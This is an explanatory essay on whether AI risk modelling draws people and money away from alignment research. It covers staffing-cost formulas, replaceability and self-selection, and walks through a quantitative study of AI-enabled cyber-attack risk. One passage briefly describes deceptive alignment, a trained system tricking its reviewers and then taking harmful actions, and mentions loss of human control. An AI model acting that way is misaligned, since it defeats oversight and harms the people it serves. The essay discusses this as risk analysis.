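# The opportunity cost of AI risk modelling: who does the work, and what alignment research gives up for it

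## What AI risk modelling is and why its cost is disputed

AI risk modelling means working out how an AI system could lead to harm and estimating how likely and how large that harm would be. It borrows most of its methods from older fields such as nuclear power, aviation and insurance, and its results are meant for developers and regulators who have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Risk modelling may compete for people and money with technical alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Alignment research is done mostly by people trained in machine learning. People disagree about how serious this competition is. One argument for funding risk modelling is that it takes very little away from alignment research, because actuaries, reliability engineers, forecasters and policy analysts can do it, and few of them would otherwise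 do alignment research.

### Scenario building and risk estimation

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as scenario building combined with risk estimation. The paper was written mostly at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Scenario building lays out the causal steps that lead from a hazard (the source of a risk) to a harm, and risk estimation assigns a likelihood and a severity to those steps. The paper argues for doing both because an estimate made without scenarios may leave out much of the risk, while someone weighing the risk against the benefits of release can do little with a scenario that has no estimate.

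Their example of a chain begins when a developer releases a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, without sufficient safeguards. The model can devise a convincing phishing scheme (fraudulent messages that trick people into handing over access). The chain then branches on whether attackers adapt the model for malicious use, if so, whether existing defences can detect the new method, and if not, whether the attack compromises critical national infrastructure. The outcomes range from a minor disruption to a widespread failure of the power grid.

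A modeller turns this tree into an estimate by giving each answer a probability that takes the earlier answers into account. In an invented example, attackers have a one in two chance of adapting the model, defences then have a one in five chance of missing the attack, and an undetected attack has a one in twenty chance of getting into critical infrastructure. The whole sequence therefore has a one in 200 chance. A full model would also estimate how often such sequences start and how much damage each one does.

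The multiplication is easier than the rest of the modelling. Attackers learn from failed attempts, for instance, so Touzet and colleagues warn that a model which treats attempts as independent will understate the chance of an eventual breach. There is also little historical data on AI-enabled harm, so modellers rely on expert elicitation, a structured way of obtaining probability estimates from specialists. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six steps, after which a modeller can state the probability that annual damage from cyber attacks will exceed a given sum.

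Capability evaluation, which people often confuse with risk modelling, measures what an AI model can do, such as how many hacking exercises it solves or how well it answers questions about virology. The scores are an input to a risk model, but they don't show who would use the AI model, against which targets, or whether the defences would hold. In the phishing example, a modeller can learn a fair amount about the opening event from a good evaluation, but much less about the power grid.

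General AI forecasting overlaps with risk modelling more than evaluation does. Forecasters estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability, how quickly firms will adopt them, or how they will affect employment. Some also put probabilities on catastrophes. But a forecast can be just a number, and someone can forecast well without describing the steps from a particular system to a particular harm. A risk modeller has to describe those steps, and may then use forecasts to estimate some of them.

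Technical alignment researchers try to change the AI system, whereas a risk model could describe a loss of control, in which people can no longer oversee, correct or shut down the system, in great detail without changing it. The knowledge that the two kinds of work require is harder to separate. Touzet and colleagues give the example of deceptive alignment, where training rewards outputs that trick human reviewers and the resulting system goes on to take harmful actions that nobody asked for. Estimating how likely this is requires a view about how training shapes a model's behaviour, which few people outside machine learning have. The later steps of the phishing chain mostly require knowledge of criminals and computer networks. An argument about who can do "risk modelling" may therefore be right for one of these kinds of model and wrong for the other.

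### Where the demand comes from

Most of the recent urgency comes from the European Union. In July 2025 the European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. One chapter covers the providers of the most advanced models, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces its text. Signatories agree to develop scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, use those scenarios to model the risk with "at least state-of-the-art" methods, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. They agree to do this before placing a model on the market, and to proceed only if they find the risks acceptable. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, thought the chapter might also indicate what the rest of the world will come to expect of frontier developers.

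It is less clear how much work the Code creates. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these obligations. Under the Code, a provider can also estimate risk with a single word, such as "moderate" or "critical", or use a more demanding format, such as a range of probabilities paired with a range of damages in euros. A company in a hurry could presumably produce an estimate with little analysis behind it.

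But the words "state-of-the-art" mean that the minimum rises whenever someone publishes a better method. Jan and Charbel based their case on this point in *A call for better risk modelling*, nine months before enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026. They call the subject very neglected, with few public risk models and many much-discussed dangers that nobody has modelled rigorously, and they argue that outside researchers who improve the methods could in theory oblige companies to adopt them. This hopeful reading depends on the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the Code, agreeing about what the state of the art is and being willing to insist on it, but it still gives people outside the companies a reason to do the work.

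The AI Office also needs people. In a statement reprinted by the Future of Life Institute with the chapter, the chairs and vice-chairs asked the Commission to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They wanted technical recruits as strong as those the UK's AI Security Institute had hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and they described the market for such people as extremely tight. So at least some of the demand that comes with the Code is for machine-learning talent.

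Developers' own safety frameworks, in which companies set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous, are a weaker source of demand for risk modelling. Murray and colleagues (December 2025) observed that these frameworks set capability thresholds, attach safeguards to each one and call for evaluations to check whether a model has reached it. None of that requires an estimate of harm. Murray and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A developer would need a risk model to meet a standard of that kind. The Code may be pushing frameworks in this direction. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, drew mainly on the Code to write an example framework for a hypothetical developer, with separate stages for identifying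 and analysing risks.

### What it means for the work to be cheap

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that someone gives up by using a resource for one purpose. It can be quite different from a salary. If an interpretability researcher (someone who studies the internal workings of AI models) spends a year on cyber-attack scenarios, alignment research loses the interpretability work they would have done that year. If an actuary does the same work, an insurer or a pension fund loses a year of actuarial work instead.

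The opportunity cost of an activity depends on what people would actually have done instead, which may be less valuable than they like to think. One commenter on *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program*, a large philanthropic funder's announcement of grants for forecasting, doubted that forecasting platforms were worth the opportunity cost of the people who spend time on them. The same commenter had once been somewhat hooked on Metaculus, one of those platforms. If those hours mostly replaced something worse, like social media, as the commenter conceded they perhaps had, their opportunity cost was almost zero.

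Comparative advantage is the ability to do a task while giving up less of other valuable work than someone else would. The person who is best at the task may not have it. Our interpretability researcher might build a somewhat better model of cyber attacks than the actuary could, but it would still make sense to give the job to the actuary if the researcher could spend that year on far more valuable work.

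No author appears to set out in full the argument that risk modelling is cheap for alignment research. Put together from parts that turn up separately, it has three premises:

1. People from other professions can do the work.
2. Those people would otherwise have contributed little to alignment research.
3. The work uses no other input that alignment research is short of.

If all three are true, risk modelling takes almost nothing away from alignment research. This conclusion depends on all three. For example, if a team of actuaries cannot model deceptive alignment without help, a machine-learning researcher has to join them, which takes up time that could go to alignment research.

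Even if outsiders can do risk modelling, those who apply may be the ones who care most about AI, and some of them might otherwise have retrained as alignment researchers. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute best known for its work on alignment, a former ExxonMobil engineer describes a profession that includes failure analysis, the investigation of near misses and probabilistic risk assessment (a method from nuclear engineering that calculates accident frequencies from chains of component failures). Risk modelling calls for very similar skills, which supports the idea that outsiders can do it. But the engineer now uses those concepts to understand the problems of machine learning itself, so the alternative to risk modelling is not always a return to the oil industry. This is only one career, so it is weak evidence for either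 point.

Even a risk modelling team of outsiders with no interest in alignment can use resources that alignment researchers need. It may draw on the same AI safety budget, ask for access to unreleased models, or take up senior researchers' time on expert panels. Murray and colleagues mention a lack of experts who know both AI and a specific field of risk, which led them to explore using language models as estimators. When an alignment team wants the same experts, risk modelling has an opportunity cost that a staff list would not show.

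### The dispute in print

The published arguments closest to this one address it indirectly. Jan and Charbel urge more people in AI safety to take up risk modelling, which means recruiting from the pool that, under this argument, would be left alone. They also recommend studying the practices of aviation and healthcare, but a researcher can use a fault tree (a diagram that traces a failure back to its causes) without hiring an aviation engineer.

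*Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?*, a 2022 forum post, gives the clearest statement of the opposing worry. It responded to a philanthropic fund's prize of up to $1.5 million for work that changed the fund's estimates of AI risk. The author feared that the money would draw people into forecasting who would otherwise have looked for solutions to the alignment problem. The author also expected forecasting to reach diminishing returns sooner than work on solutions, and thought that people who work directly on a problem learn much of what a forecaster could tell them about its prospects. One commenter replied that somebody still has to establish how high a priority AI is. By the next day the author had partly retreated, conceding that evidence about particular cases would probably outweigh these general arguments.

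The worry in that post is about people who could do either job. It is a serious objection to a prize that attracts alignment researchers, but a very weak one to hiring an actuary who had no prospect of becoming an alignment researcher. Whether it applies to risk modelling therefore depends on who does the work.

A later dispute was about money. In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a former top-ranked player on the prediction-market site Manifold roughly estimated that effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, had spent nearly $100 million and thousands of person-years on forecasting. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which has received a good part of that money, replied that forecasting research had informed important decisions, though much of the evidence was confidential. He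 or she also proposed "AI measurement" as a separate funding area alongside technical safety research and governance. Another commenter had already pointed out that if forecasting counts as AI safety work, its funding has to be justified against everything else in the AI safety budget. The same applies to risk modelling. A grant to a team of actuaries could have paid for alignment research instead, unless the funder would not have spent it on alignment or there are no more good alignment researchers to fund.

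That last possibility is why the answer matters most to funders. If alignment research is short of people but not money, a funder can pay for outside risk modellers and give up little. If it is short of money, it doesn't matter that the modellers are actuaries with other jobs, because the money paid to them could have gone to alignment research. Research organisations face a smaller version of the same problem when they are asked to lend staff to a modelling project. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of posts and documents on hiring, describes a field with plenty of young technical researchers and too few senior ones to mentor them, so lending out a senior researcher for three months probably sets alignment research back more than lending out a junior one. How much the question matters to people choosing a career depends on their background. A mid-career actuary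 who doesn't want to retrain can mostly ignore it, but a doctoral student in machine learning who is drawn to risk analysis has to consider what alignment research would lose.

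## How the opportunity cost is calculated

Suppose either of two people could build a risk model. In a month, a machine-learning researcher can produce 4 units of alignment work or 4 units of risk modelling, and a reliability engineer can produce 0.5 units of alignment work or 2 units of risk modelling. The researcher is better at both jobs, but gives up 1 unit of alignment work for each unit of risk modelling, while the engineer gives up only 0.25. If a developer needs 4 units of risk modelling, the researcher can produce them in one month, and alignment research loses 4 units. The engineer needs two months, and alignment research loses 1 unit. The engineer therefore has the comparative advantage in risk modelling, despite being half as fast at it.

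Comparing opportunity costs shows who should do risk modelling, but how much anyone should do also depends on its value relative to alignment work. If a unit of risk modelling is worth only a tenth as much as a unit of alignment work, even the engineer should work on alignment. If it is worth three times as much, the researcher should switch to risk modelling too, at least until further risk modelling is worth less. Two people who agree on the exact opportunity cost can therefore still disagree about whether to do risk modelling, because they value the two kinds of work differently.

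The example also assumes that both workers would otherwise spend the month on alignment. Most reliability engineers wouldn't, so the calculation for a real team has to allow for that.

### The cost of a team

For a whole team, the cost to alignment research is

C = sum of n × d × v, over all types of worker.

Here n is the number of person-years that each type of worker spends on risk modelling. The diversion share, d, is the fraction of that time that would otherwise have gone to alignment research, after allowing for replacement. The last term, v, is the value of a year of that worker's time in alignment research, where a year of an average alignment researcher's time counts as 1. The opportunity cost, C, is therefore measured in years of an average alignment researcher's work.

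The figures below are invented, and serve only to show how the formula behaves.

| Type of worker | d | v | Cost of one person-year (d × v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside professional | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Dual-skilled worker | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary machine-learning researcher | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Senior machine-learning researcher | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |

A dual-skilled worker is someone who knows both frontier AI and a second field, such as cybersecurity or risk analysis. With these figures, three teams of ten people, each working for a year, have very different costs:

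- Ten outside professionals cost 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 researcher-years.
- Six outside professionals, three dual-skilled workers and one senior researcher cost 0.06 + 0.72 + 1.8 = 2.58.
- Two outside professionals, four dual-skilled workers and four ordinary researchers cost 0.02 + 0.96 + 3.6 = 4.58.

Outsiders make up most of the second team, but the six of them account for only about 2% of its opportunity cost, while the one senior researcher accounts for about 70%. Borrowing the senior researcher for three months instead of a year would lower the total to 1.23, a much larger reduction than replacing all six outsiders with people whose opportunity cost is zero.

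The result also changes little if the outsiders' figures are quite wrong. If their diversion share were 0.3 instead of 0.05, the opportunity cost of ten outsiders would still be only 0.6.

But the formula measures only years of work, not what the team produces. If the ten outsiders can model losses from AI-enabled fraud but not deceptive alignment, the opportunity cost of 0.1 applies only to modelling fraud.

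Real values of d and v are hard to get, although employers could supply rough ones. *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, suggests asking an employer to choose between hiring a candidate and receiving a yearly donation. The donation at which the employer has no preference is a rough measure of what the candidate is worth to it. If an alignment lab has no preference at $800,000 for one researcher and at $400,000 for an average one, the first researcher's v is 2. 80,000 Hours also recommends asking what the other candidates would do if they didn't get the job. A risk-modelling team could get a first estimate of d by asking its own recruits what they would have done without the job.

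### Money and the work that outsiders leave

A team also costs money, some of which might have paid for alignment research. Suppose the ten outsiders cost $2 million a year, an average alignment researcher costs $400,000 a year to employ, and the funder would otherwise have spent a quarter of the budget on alignment (these figures are also invented). That quarter, $500,000, would have paid for 1.25 researcher-years, more than twelve times the 0.1 researcher-years that alignment loses through the team's staffing. If the funder would have spent the whole budget on alignment, the loss would be 5 researcher-years, more than alignment loses through the staffing of the team with four machine-learning researchers.

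The money term can therefore cancel most of what a funder gains by hiring outsiders. Money moves between causes more easily than people do. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, a philosophy paper on the ethics of careers, MacAskill (2013) calls money fungible because it can support almost any cause, whereas a worker is limited by their skills and employer. But the money term falls towards zero if alignment labs have no good researchers left to hire.

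The staffing and money terms can overlap. A grant that pays an alignment researcher to do a year of risk modelling might otherwise have paid the same person to do alignment research. In that case alignment research loses one year of work, and adding both terms would count that year twice. The money term should include only money that would otherwise have paid someone else to do alignment research.

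Outside professionals also leave work undone in their own fields. When a reliability engineer stops inspecting failures at a chemical plant, the plant may become a little less safe until it finds a replacement. That is a loss to society but not to alignment research, so it doesn't belong in C. A government deciding how to use its engineers should still take it into account.

The one exception is an outsider whose old job was already helping alignment. MacAskill describes a graduate called Sophie who could earn an average of $150,000 a year in a lucrative career, live on $50,000 and give away the other $100,000. He thinks engineering and actuarial work are among the careers suitable for this. If an actuary gave $100,000 a year to alignment labs and stopped when they took a lower-paid job in risk modelling, alignment would lose a quarter of a researcher-year at the prices above. That is 25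 times the opportunity cost in the table for an outside professional. Such actuaries must be rare, since MacAskill notes that the average person in a lucrative career gives away very little, but people who want to work on AI risk are more likely than most to give this way.

### Replaceability

When a researcher leaves a lab, the lab usually looks for someone else. MacAskill shows why this matters with a hypothetical worker, Sophie, who could take a charity job and save ten lives a week. If she turned it down, the charity would hire a slightly less efficient worker, who might save nine. Sophie's taking the job would then save only one more life a week, even though she would save ten herself.

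The same reasoning lowers d. Let p be the chance that a worker would otherwise have done alignment research, and r the share of the lost work that a replacement would do. Then d = p × (1 − r). If a researcher would certainly have stayed in alignment, and the lab finds a replacement from outside the field who is nine-tenths as good, d is 0.1. The table's figure of 0.9 for machine-learning researchers corresponds to a nine-in-ten chance of staying and no replacement. If r were 0.5, d for ordinary researchers would fall to 0.45, and the opportunity cost of the team that employs four of them would fall from 4.58 to 2.78.

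The replaceability argument shows only that someone's true impact is smaller than it looks, by an unknown amount. 80,000 Hours admits in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* that in its early days it sometimes presented a person's direct impact as typically near zero, and it has apologised for this. The reduction may be small if an employer can't hire anyone else at the same salary, or if the best candidate is far better than the next, as organisations that struggle to hire often report. Both problems are likely to be worse for senior researchers than for junior ones, so r is probably lowest for the people whose v is highest.

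*Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012), a thesis on replaceability, criticises comparing a worker with a single replacement, because in reality there is a chain of replacements. Suppose that a senior alignment researcher with a v of 2 leaves for risk modelling. A researcher from a second alignment lab takes the vacant post, and the second lab fills its own vacancy with a software engineer whose v is 0.5. If the researcher who changed labs does equally good work at either one, that move cancels out. Alignment research loses 2 and gains 0.5, so the net loss is 1.5 and d is 0.75. If the second lab finds nobody, the loss is the full 2, even if the first lab filled its post quickly. When a lab reports that it has replaced a departing researcher, the vacancy may only have moved to another lab.

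Replacement happens on the risk-modelling side too. When an alignment researcher turns down a risk-modelling job, another alignment researcher may take it, and alignment research loses a year of someone's work either way. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* argues that a person who fills a post also frees whoever would otherwise have filled it, and that the value of what the freed person does should count as well. In that case, the first researcher's decision to take the job takes little work away from alignment research. The funder's decision to create the job takes away a full year, because without the job both researchers would be working on alignment. C is the opportunity cost of having the team at all, which can be much larger than the opportunity cost of any one person's decision to join.

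An employer can use the same logic when choosing between candidates. *Altruistic organizations should consider counterfactuals*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the benefit of hiring altruistic people is only the difference between the good they do there and the good they would do elsewhere. Hiring them can still make sense if no other candidate is worth hiring, or if they are better by enough to make up for the other organisation's loss. For a risk-modelling team, this means an alignment researcher has to be better than the available engineer by more than d × v, measured in the same units.

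### Diminishing returns and complementarity

The value v depends on how many people already do alignment research, and what kind of people they are.

A worker adds less when others have already done the most valuable work. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with two people, Carlie and Dave. Carlie could produce 2 units of impact in research or 7 in outreach, while Dave could produce 1 in research or 4 in outreach. If there is room for both in outreach, they should both go there, for a total of 11. If a second person in either role would add nothing, the best arrangement puts Carlie in outreach and Dave in research, for a total of 8, compared with 6 the other way round. Dave then does research even though Carlie is better at it and he would produce more in outreach.

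This works only if Dave agrees to it. If he takes the outreach job anyway, Carlie would add nothing there and should do research, where she adds 2. An alignment researcher could be in Carlie's position. If no engineer applies for the risk modelling job, the researcher may be right to take it, even if an engineer would obviously be the better choice.

Diminishing returns lower v. In one of 80,000 Hours' models, value grows with the square root of the work done, so twice as much work gives only about 1.4 times as much value. If 400 equally good people work on alignment, the value of their research is the square root of 400, or 20. If four of them leave, it falls to about 19.9. Alignment research has then lost 1% of its people but only 0.5% of its value, so v is 0.5 for each departing researcher instead of 1. This would halve the staffing cost of every team above.

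Nobody knows whether a square root is right for alignment research. Returns could instead increase if researchers build heavily on one another's results, and 80,000 Hours also considers a case where value grows with the square of the work. In that case, losing 1% of the researchers would reduce the value of alignment research by about 2%, and every v would double. The range from 0.5 to 2 is a good reason not to treat the average researcher's value as the value of the next one to leave.

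Diminishing returns apply inside a risk-modelling team as well. A research group might need one economist, one biologist and one psychologist, and get much less from a second of each. Similarly, a team's first machine-learning researcher can probably correct the worst misunderstandings about how AI systems behave. The fourth is likely to add less but takes just as much away from alignment research, so a team with four may be giving up a lot of alignment research for what the last one or two add.

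Complementarity means that one input makes another more valuable. In 80,000 Hours' simplest version, the two inputs multiply, so if either is zero the result is zero. Increasing both by half produces 2.25 times as much, while doubling only one produces twice as much.

This helps to explain why a senior researcher might have a v of 2. Suppose the researcher does the average 1 unit of alignment work and mentors four junior researchers, each of whom would produce 1 unit with a mentor and 0.75 without. If the researcher moves to risk modelling, alignment research loses 1 unit of the researcher's own work and 1 unit of the juniors' work. v could be higher still if experienced mentors are scarce, as the evidence on talent shortages suggests.

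Money and people are complements too. In another example from 80,000 Hours, a community has 30 people like Carlie and 30 like Dave. Each Carlie can either do 3 units of direct work or earn $4 to donate. Each Dave can either do 1 unit or earn $2. Each direct worker costs $2. If all the Daves earn money, their $60 pays for all 30 Carlies to work directly, and they produce 90 units. If 20 Carlies earn money instead, their $80 pays for the other 10 Carlies and the 30 Daves, who produce 60 units. So the Daves should earn the money, even though each Carlie could earn twice as much.

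In alignment research, a shortage of good researchers raises the staffing cost and lowers the money term, and a shortage of money does the opposite. A calculation that uses high values for both v and the money term therefore needs some explanation. Both could be high if the field lacks money for junior researchers and can't hire enough senior ones at any salary.

Risk modelling and alignment research may be complements. If a good risk model showed that one type of failure caused most of the danger, alignment researchers could concentrate on it, which would make up for some of the alignment research given up to build the model. That gain is a benefit of risk modelling, so it belongs in the decision about how much to do. Subtracting it from C would present the work's usefulness as a low opportunity cost, which is a different reason for funding it.

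### Why people who switch are not typical

The table gives every outside professional the same d and v, as if a team picked its actuaries at random. But actuaries choose whether to apply, and people who choose a job tend to differ from those who could have chosen it but didn't. The economist A. D. Roy's 1951 model of how people choose between occupations explains why.

Roy imagined a village where people either fish or hunt rabbits. Taber (2015), in *The Roy Model*, lecture slides that set out the mathematics, begins with a simple rule. Everyone knows how many fish and how many rabbits they could catch, multiplies each number by its price, and takes the job that pays more. One would expect the best fishermen to fish and the best hunters to hunt, and often they do. But suppose that a fish and a rabbit sell for the same price, and that three villagers could catch the following (invented numbers):

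- The first could catch 1 fish or 2 rabbits, and hunts.
- The second could catch 9 fish or 6 rabbits, and fishes.
- The third could catch 16 fish or 8 rabbits, and fishes.

The best hunter in the village fishes, and the only person who hunts is the worst at it. This happens because people who are good at one job are also good at the other, but skill affects the catch much more in fishing. If the two skills were negatively related, the best hunters would hunt and the best fishermen would fish. Taber shows that when skills follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, at least one of the two jobs must attract people who are better than average at it, but the other may not.

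*The Roy Model of Self-Selection* (Hotz, 2011) follows a 1987 paper by George Borjas in applying the Roy model to people who leave one labour market for another. The example is migration from Mexico to the United States, but a change of profession works the same way. Suppose average earnings in the two places are about equal. If both places reward similar skills, the people who leave are above average in both when the new place has a wider spread of earnings, and below average in both when it has a narrower one. If the places reward sufficiently different skills, the people who leave come from the bottom of the old earnings distribution and join the top of the new one, which Hotz calls "refugee" sorting. In this model, nobody moves from the top of one distribution to the bottom of the other, because they would lose income and get nothing in return.

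Any of these patterns could hold for risk modelling. A non-profit with a narrow pay scale might attract weaker actuaries if the job needs the same skills as insurance. If it needs quite different skills, the recruits might include a mediocre actuary who was bored by insurance and trained neural networks in the evenings. That person could be an excellent risk modeller, but could also have been a decent alignment researcher, so their d and v are both higher than an ordinary actuary's.

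The difference can be large. Suppose that in a profession of 1,000 actuaries, 20 follow AI safety closely, half of those 20 would otherwise retrain as alignment researchers, and nobody else would. The average diversion share across the profession is then 0.01. But if a risk-modelling team hires ten actuaries and six of them come from the group of 20, its diversion share is 6 × 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.3. Alignment loses 0.6 researcher-years if v stays at 0.2, and 1.2 if these actuaries are good enough at machine learning to have a v of 0.4. These figures are also invented, but 1.2 is twelve times what the table gives for ten outsiders.

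Hotz similarly points out that the difference between the average earnings of hunters and fishermen doesn't show what a fisherman would earn by hunting, because each average covers only people who chose that job. In the same way, the average actuary's prospects in alignment research are a poor guide to those of an actuary who has applied for a job in AI risk.

The villagers in Roy's model care only about income, so the model is a poor fit for applicants who would take a pay cut because they worry about AI. That worry probably raises d further. A funder who wants to know d should ask the applicants what else they were considering rather than rely on what people in their profession usually do.

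## The tasks inside a risk model and the skills they need

The formula for opportunity cost requires the number of person-years each type of worker spends on a risk model. The best public evidence comes from risk models of cyber attacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied SaferAI's six-step method to nine kinds of attack and described where they consulted outside experts. Cyber attacks are fairly easy to model because they are common and most of the harm is financial.

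| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Main skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose scenarios | Lists of attackers, targets and methods of attack | Nine scenarios | Cybersecurity |
| 2. Break them into parameters | A scenario and a catalogue of attack tactics | Quantities and probabilities to estimate | Cybersecurity and fault-tree analysis |
| 3. Estimate baseline risk | Crime statistics, incident reports, case studies | Expected annual damage without AI | Data research and cybersecurity |
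| 4. Choose key risk indicators | Published AI benchmarks | Benchmark tasks in order of difficulty | AI evaluation and cybersecurity |
| 5. Estimate uplift | The baseline, the ordered tasks and expert opinion | New parameter values for each level of AI ability | Cybersecurity combined with AI, and some forecasting |
| 6. Combine the estimates | Each estimator's values and ranges | A probability distribution for annual damage | Statistics |

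The last column is inferred from the tasks. The only professions Murray and colleagues name when describing this work are cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments).

### Choosing scenarios and breaking them down

The modellers started from three lists. The first ranks attackers from OC1, an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 to spend, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The second groups targets, such as banks and hospitals or power and water companies. The third covers attack methods, such as phishing and ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until they pay). In the companion methodology paper, Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and attack method.

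The modellers shortened the list by favouring attacks that had been common and removing near-duplicates, unrealistic combinations and attacks where they expected AI to make little difference. Four cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds went through several versions of the list with them. The final nine include invoice fraud by an amateur, ransomware attacks on small and large firms, sabotage of an electricity company, and theft of weapons designs by a state.

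A list that favours common attacks will tend to miss new ones. Experts suggested to the modellers that an AI agent might one day attack self-driving cars with a worm that uses AI, but none of the nine scenarios resembles that. The modellers thought such attacks would make up only a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. Judging whether they were right takes some knowledge of both cyber crime and where AI is heading.

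In the second step, each scenario becomes a product of four factors:

Annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

To use invented figures, if 100 criminal groups each made 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeeded and each success caused $500,000 of damage, the total damage would be $50 million a year.

Estimating an attack's chance of success takes the most work. MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do, lists 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access and stealing passwords. The modellers generally include a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack. They then multiply the probabilities of success at each tactic, given success at the one before. If an attack needs six tactics and each has a 70% chance of working, the attack succeeds about 12% of the time. If AI raised each chance to 75%, the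 attack would succeed about 18% of the time, an increase of about half. Small errors in the experts' estimates compound in the same way.

A reliability engineer would recognise this structure, since the modellers took it largely from fault-tree analysis. But filling it in requires detailed knowledge of attacks. For instance, attackers have to avoid detection throughout an attack, so an estimate of how often they gain access may already account for the times defenders catch them. In such cases the modellers set the "defence evasion" tactic's chance of success to 100%, to avoid counting the risk of detection twice.

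They also had to decide how finely to divide an attack. Experts often find small steps easier to estimate, and benchmarks usually test narrow abilities, which match small steps better. But two experts estimating the same small step may have different methods of attack in mind. Murray and colleagues warn that the combined estimates may then describe no attack that could actually happen.

### Estimating the risk without AI

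The baseline is the damage that attackers would cause without any useful help from AI. The modellers collected figures from police forces, government agencies, security companies and news reports, and added case studies. One cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline model, and the modellers usually accepted the expert's suggested changes.

The data are poor because criminals rarely publicise failed attacks, and firms often keep quiet about successful ones to protect their reputations. Published figures for the same statistic can also differ widely, so much of the work in this step is deciding which ones to believe.

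The modellers ran a small test of whether expert review catches mistakes. They secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities in a model, wrote false justifications for them, and sent the model to one of their cybersecurity reviewers, who objected to all three. One reviewer and three errors are weak evidence, but the result suggests that a specialist can notice a wrong number even when it comes with a plausible explanation. Nobody appears to have given the same test to an actuary or a forecaster, so the test doesn't show how much worse a generalist would have done. Murray and colleagues worry that seeing a finished model pulls reviewers' own estimates towards it, so they could miss smaller errors.

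Since the baseline leaves AI out, an ordinary security specialist can probably review it without knowing much about machine learning.

### From benchmark scores to uplift

The model accounts for AI through key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities that modellers use to estimate the parameters. The modellers considered two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two. Most of the others relied on multiple-choice questions or used an AI system to grade the answers. The two they kept were Cybench, which consists of hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which consists of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Neither tests an AI system's ability to deceive people, even though the phishing scenarios depend on it.

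The method requires tasks ranked by difficulty. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took on each task. BountyBench has no reliable equivalent, so the modellers had a language model rank the BountyBench tasks and asked a cybersecurity expert to check part of the ranking.

Real AI systems don't follow such a ranking very closely. The best system the modellers knew of on BountyBench had solved the tasks they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47. They needed a single level of ability, so they added up those ranks, which gave 113, and then counted up from the easiest task for as long as the running total of ranks stayed within 113. The first 14 ranks add up to 105, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. A specialist in cyber crime may have no particular insight into whether this fairly summarises what the system can do, because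 that is a question about AI.

The fifth step is to estimate uplift, which is how much using AI increases attackers' ability. In one scenario, a criminal group of about ten people attacks small and medium-sized firms with ransomware. For this scenario, the modellers ran a Delphi study, in which experts discuss their estimates and then revise them. The modellers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part.

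Each expert had to imagine that the criminals had full access to an AI system that could do a particular benchmark task but nothing harder, and then estimate each parameter. With ten parameters and five levels of ability, this came to 50 estimates. For each one, the expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, a level of confidence in that range, and reasons. The group then met online, where superforecasters questioned their reasoning, and everyone estimated again. If all nine completed both rounds, a single scenario required 900 estimates. Murray and colleagues say that one risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

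Experts on cyber attacks weren't always good at making estimates about them. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the baseline, which the expert had apparently ignored, and another gave identical answers for every task linked to one parameter. The experts also disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The modellers had expected some problems like these, so they gave the experts forecasting advice and simple exercises beforehand. The superforecasters were therefore useful here, although their job was to improve the specialists' estimates rather than make their own.

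Repeating the study for all nine scenarios would have taken up to 81 part-time months of expert work. Instead, language models estimated the uplift in the other eight, and one cybersecurity expert checked all their estimates for implausible values.

### Combining the estimates

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws a random value for each uncertain parameter from that expert's ranges, and records the annual damage those values produce. Taking all the values from the same expert preserves the links between their estimates. For example, someone who expects AI to attract many new criminals may also expect it to make their attacks more successful.

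For quantities, the computer fits a curve with a lower limit *a*, a most likely value *m* and an upper limit *b*, and the average of the curve is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) ÷ 6. If the damage from an attack is most likely to be $300,000, but could be as low as $100,000 or as high as $2 million, the average is $550,000. The expert's view of the worst plausible case can therefore change the average a lot. Anyone with good statistical training, including many actuaries and engineers, could run this step, but it wouldn't help them correct an expert who had misjudged the worst case.

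In seven of the nine scenarios, the modelled expected damage was higher when attackers used the best AI systems of around October 2025 than in the baseline. The largest increase was in phishing by amateurs. AI did not consistently help weaker attackers more than stronger ones, and none of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

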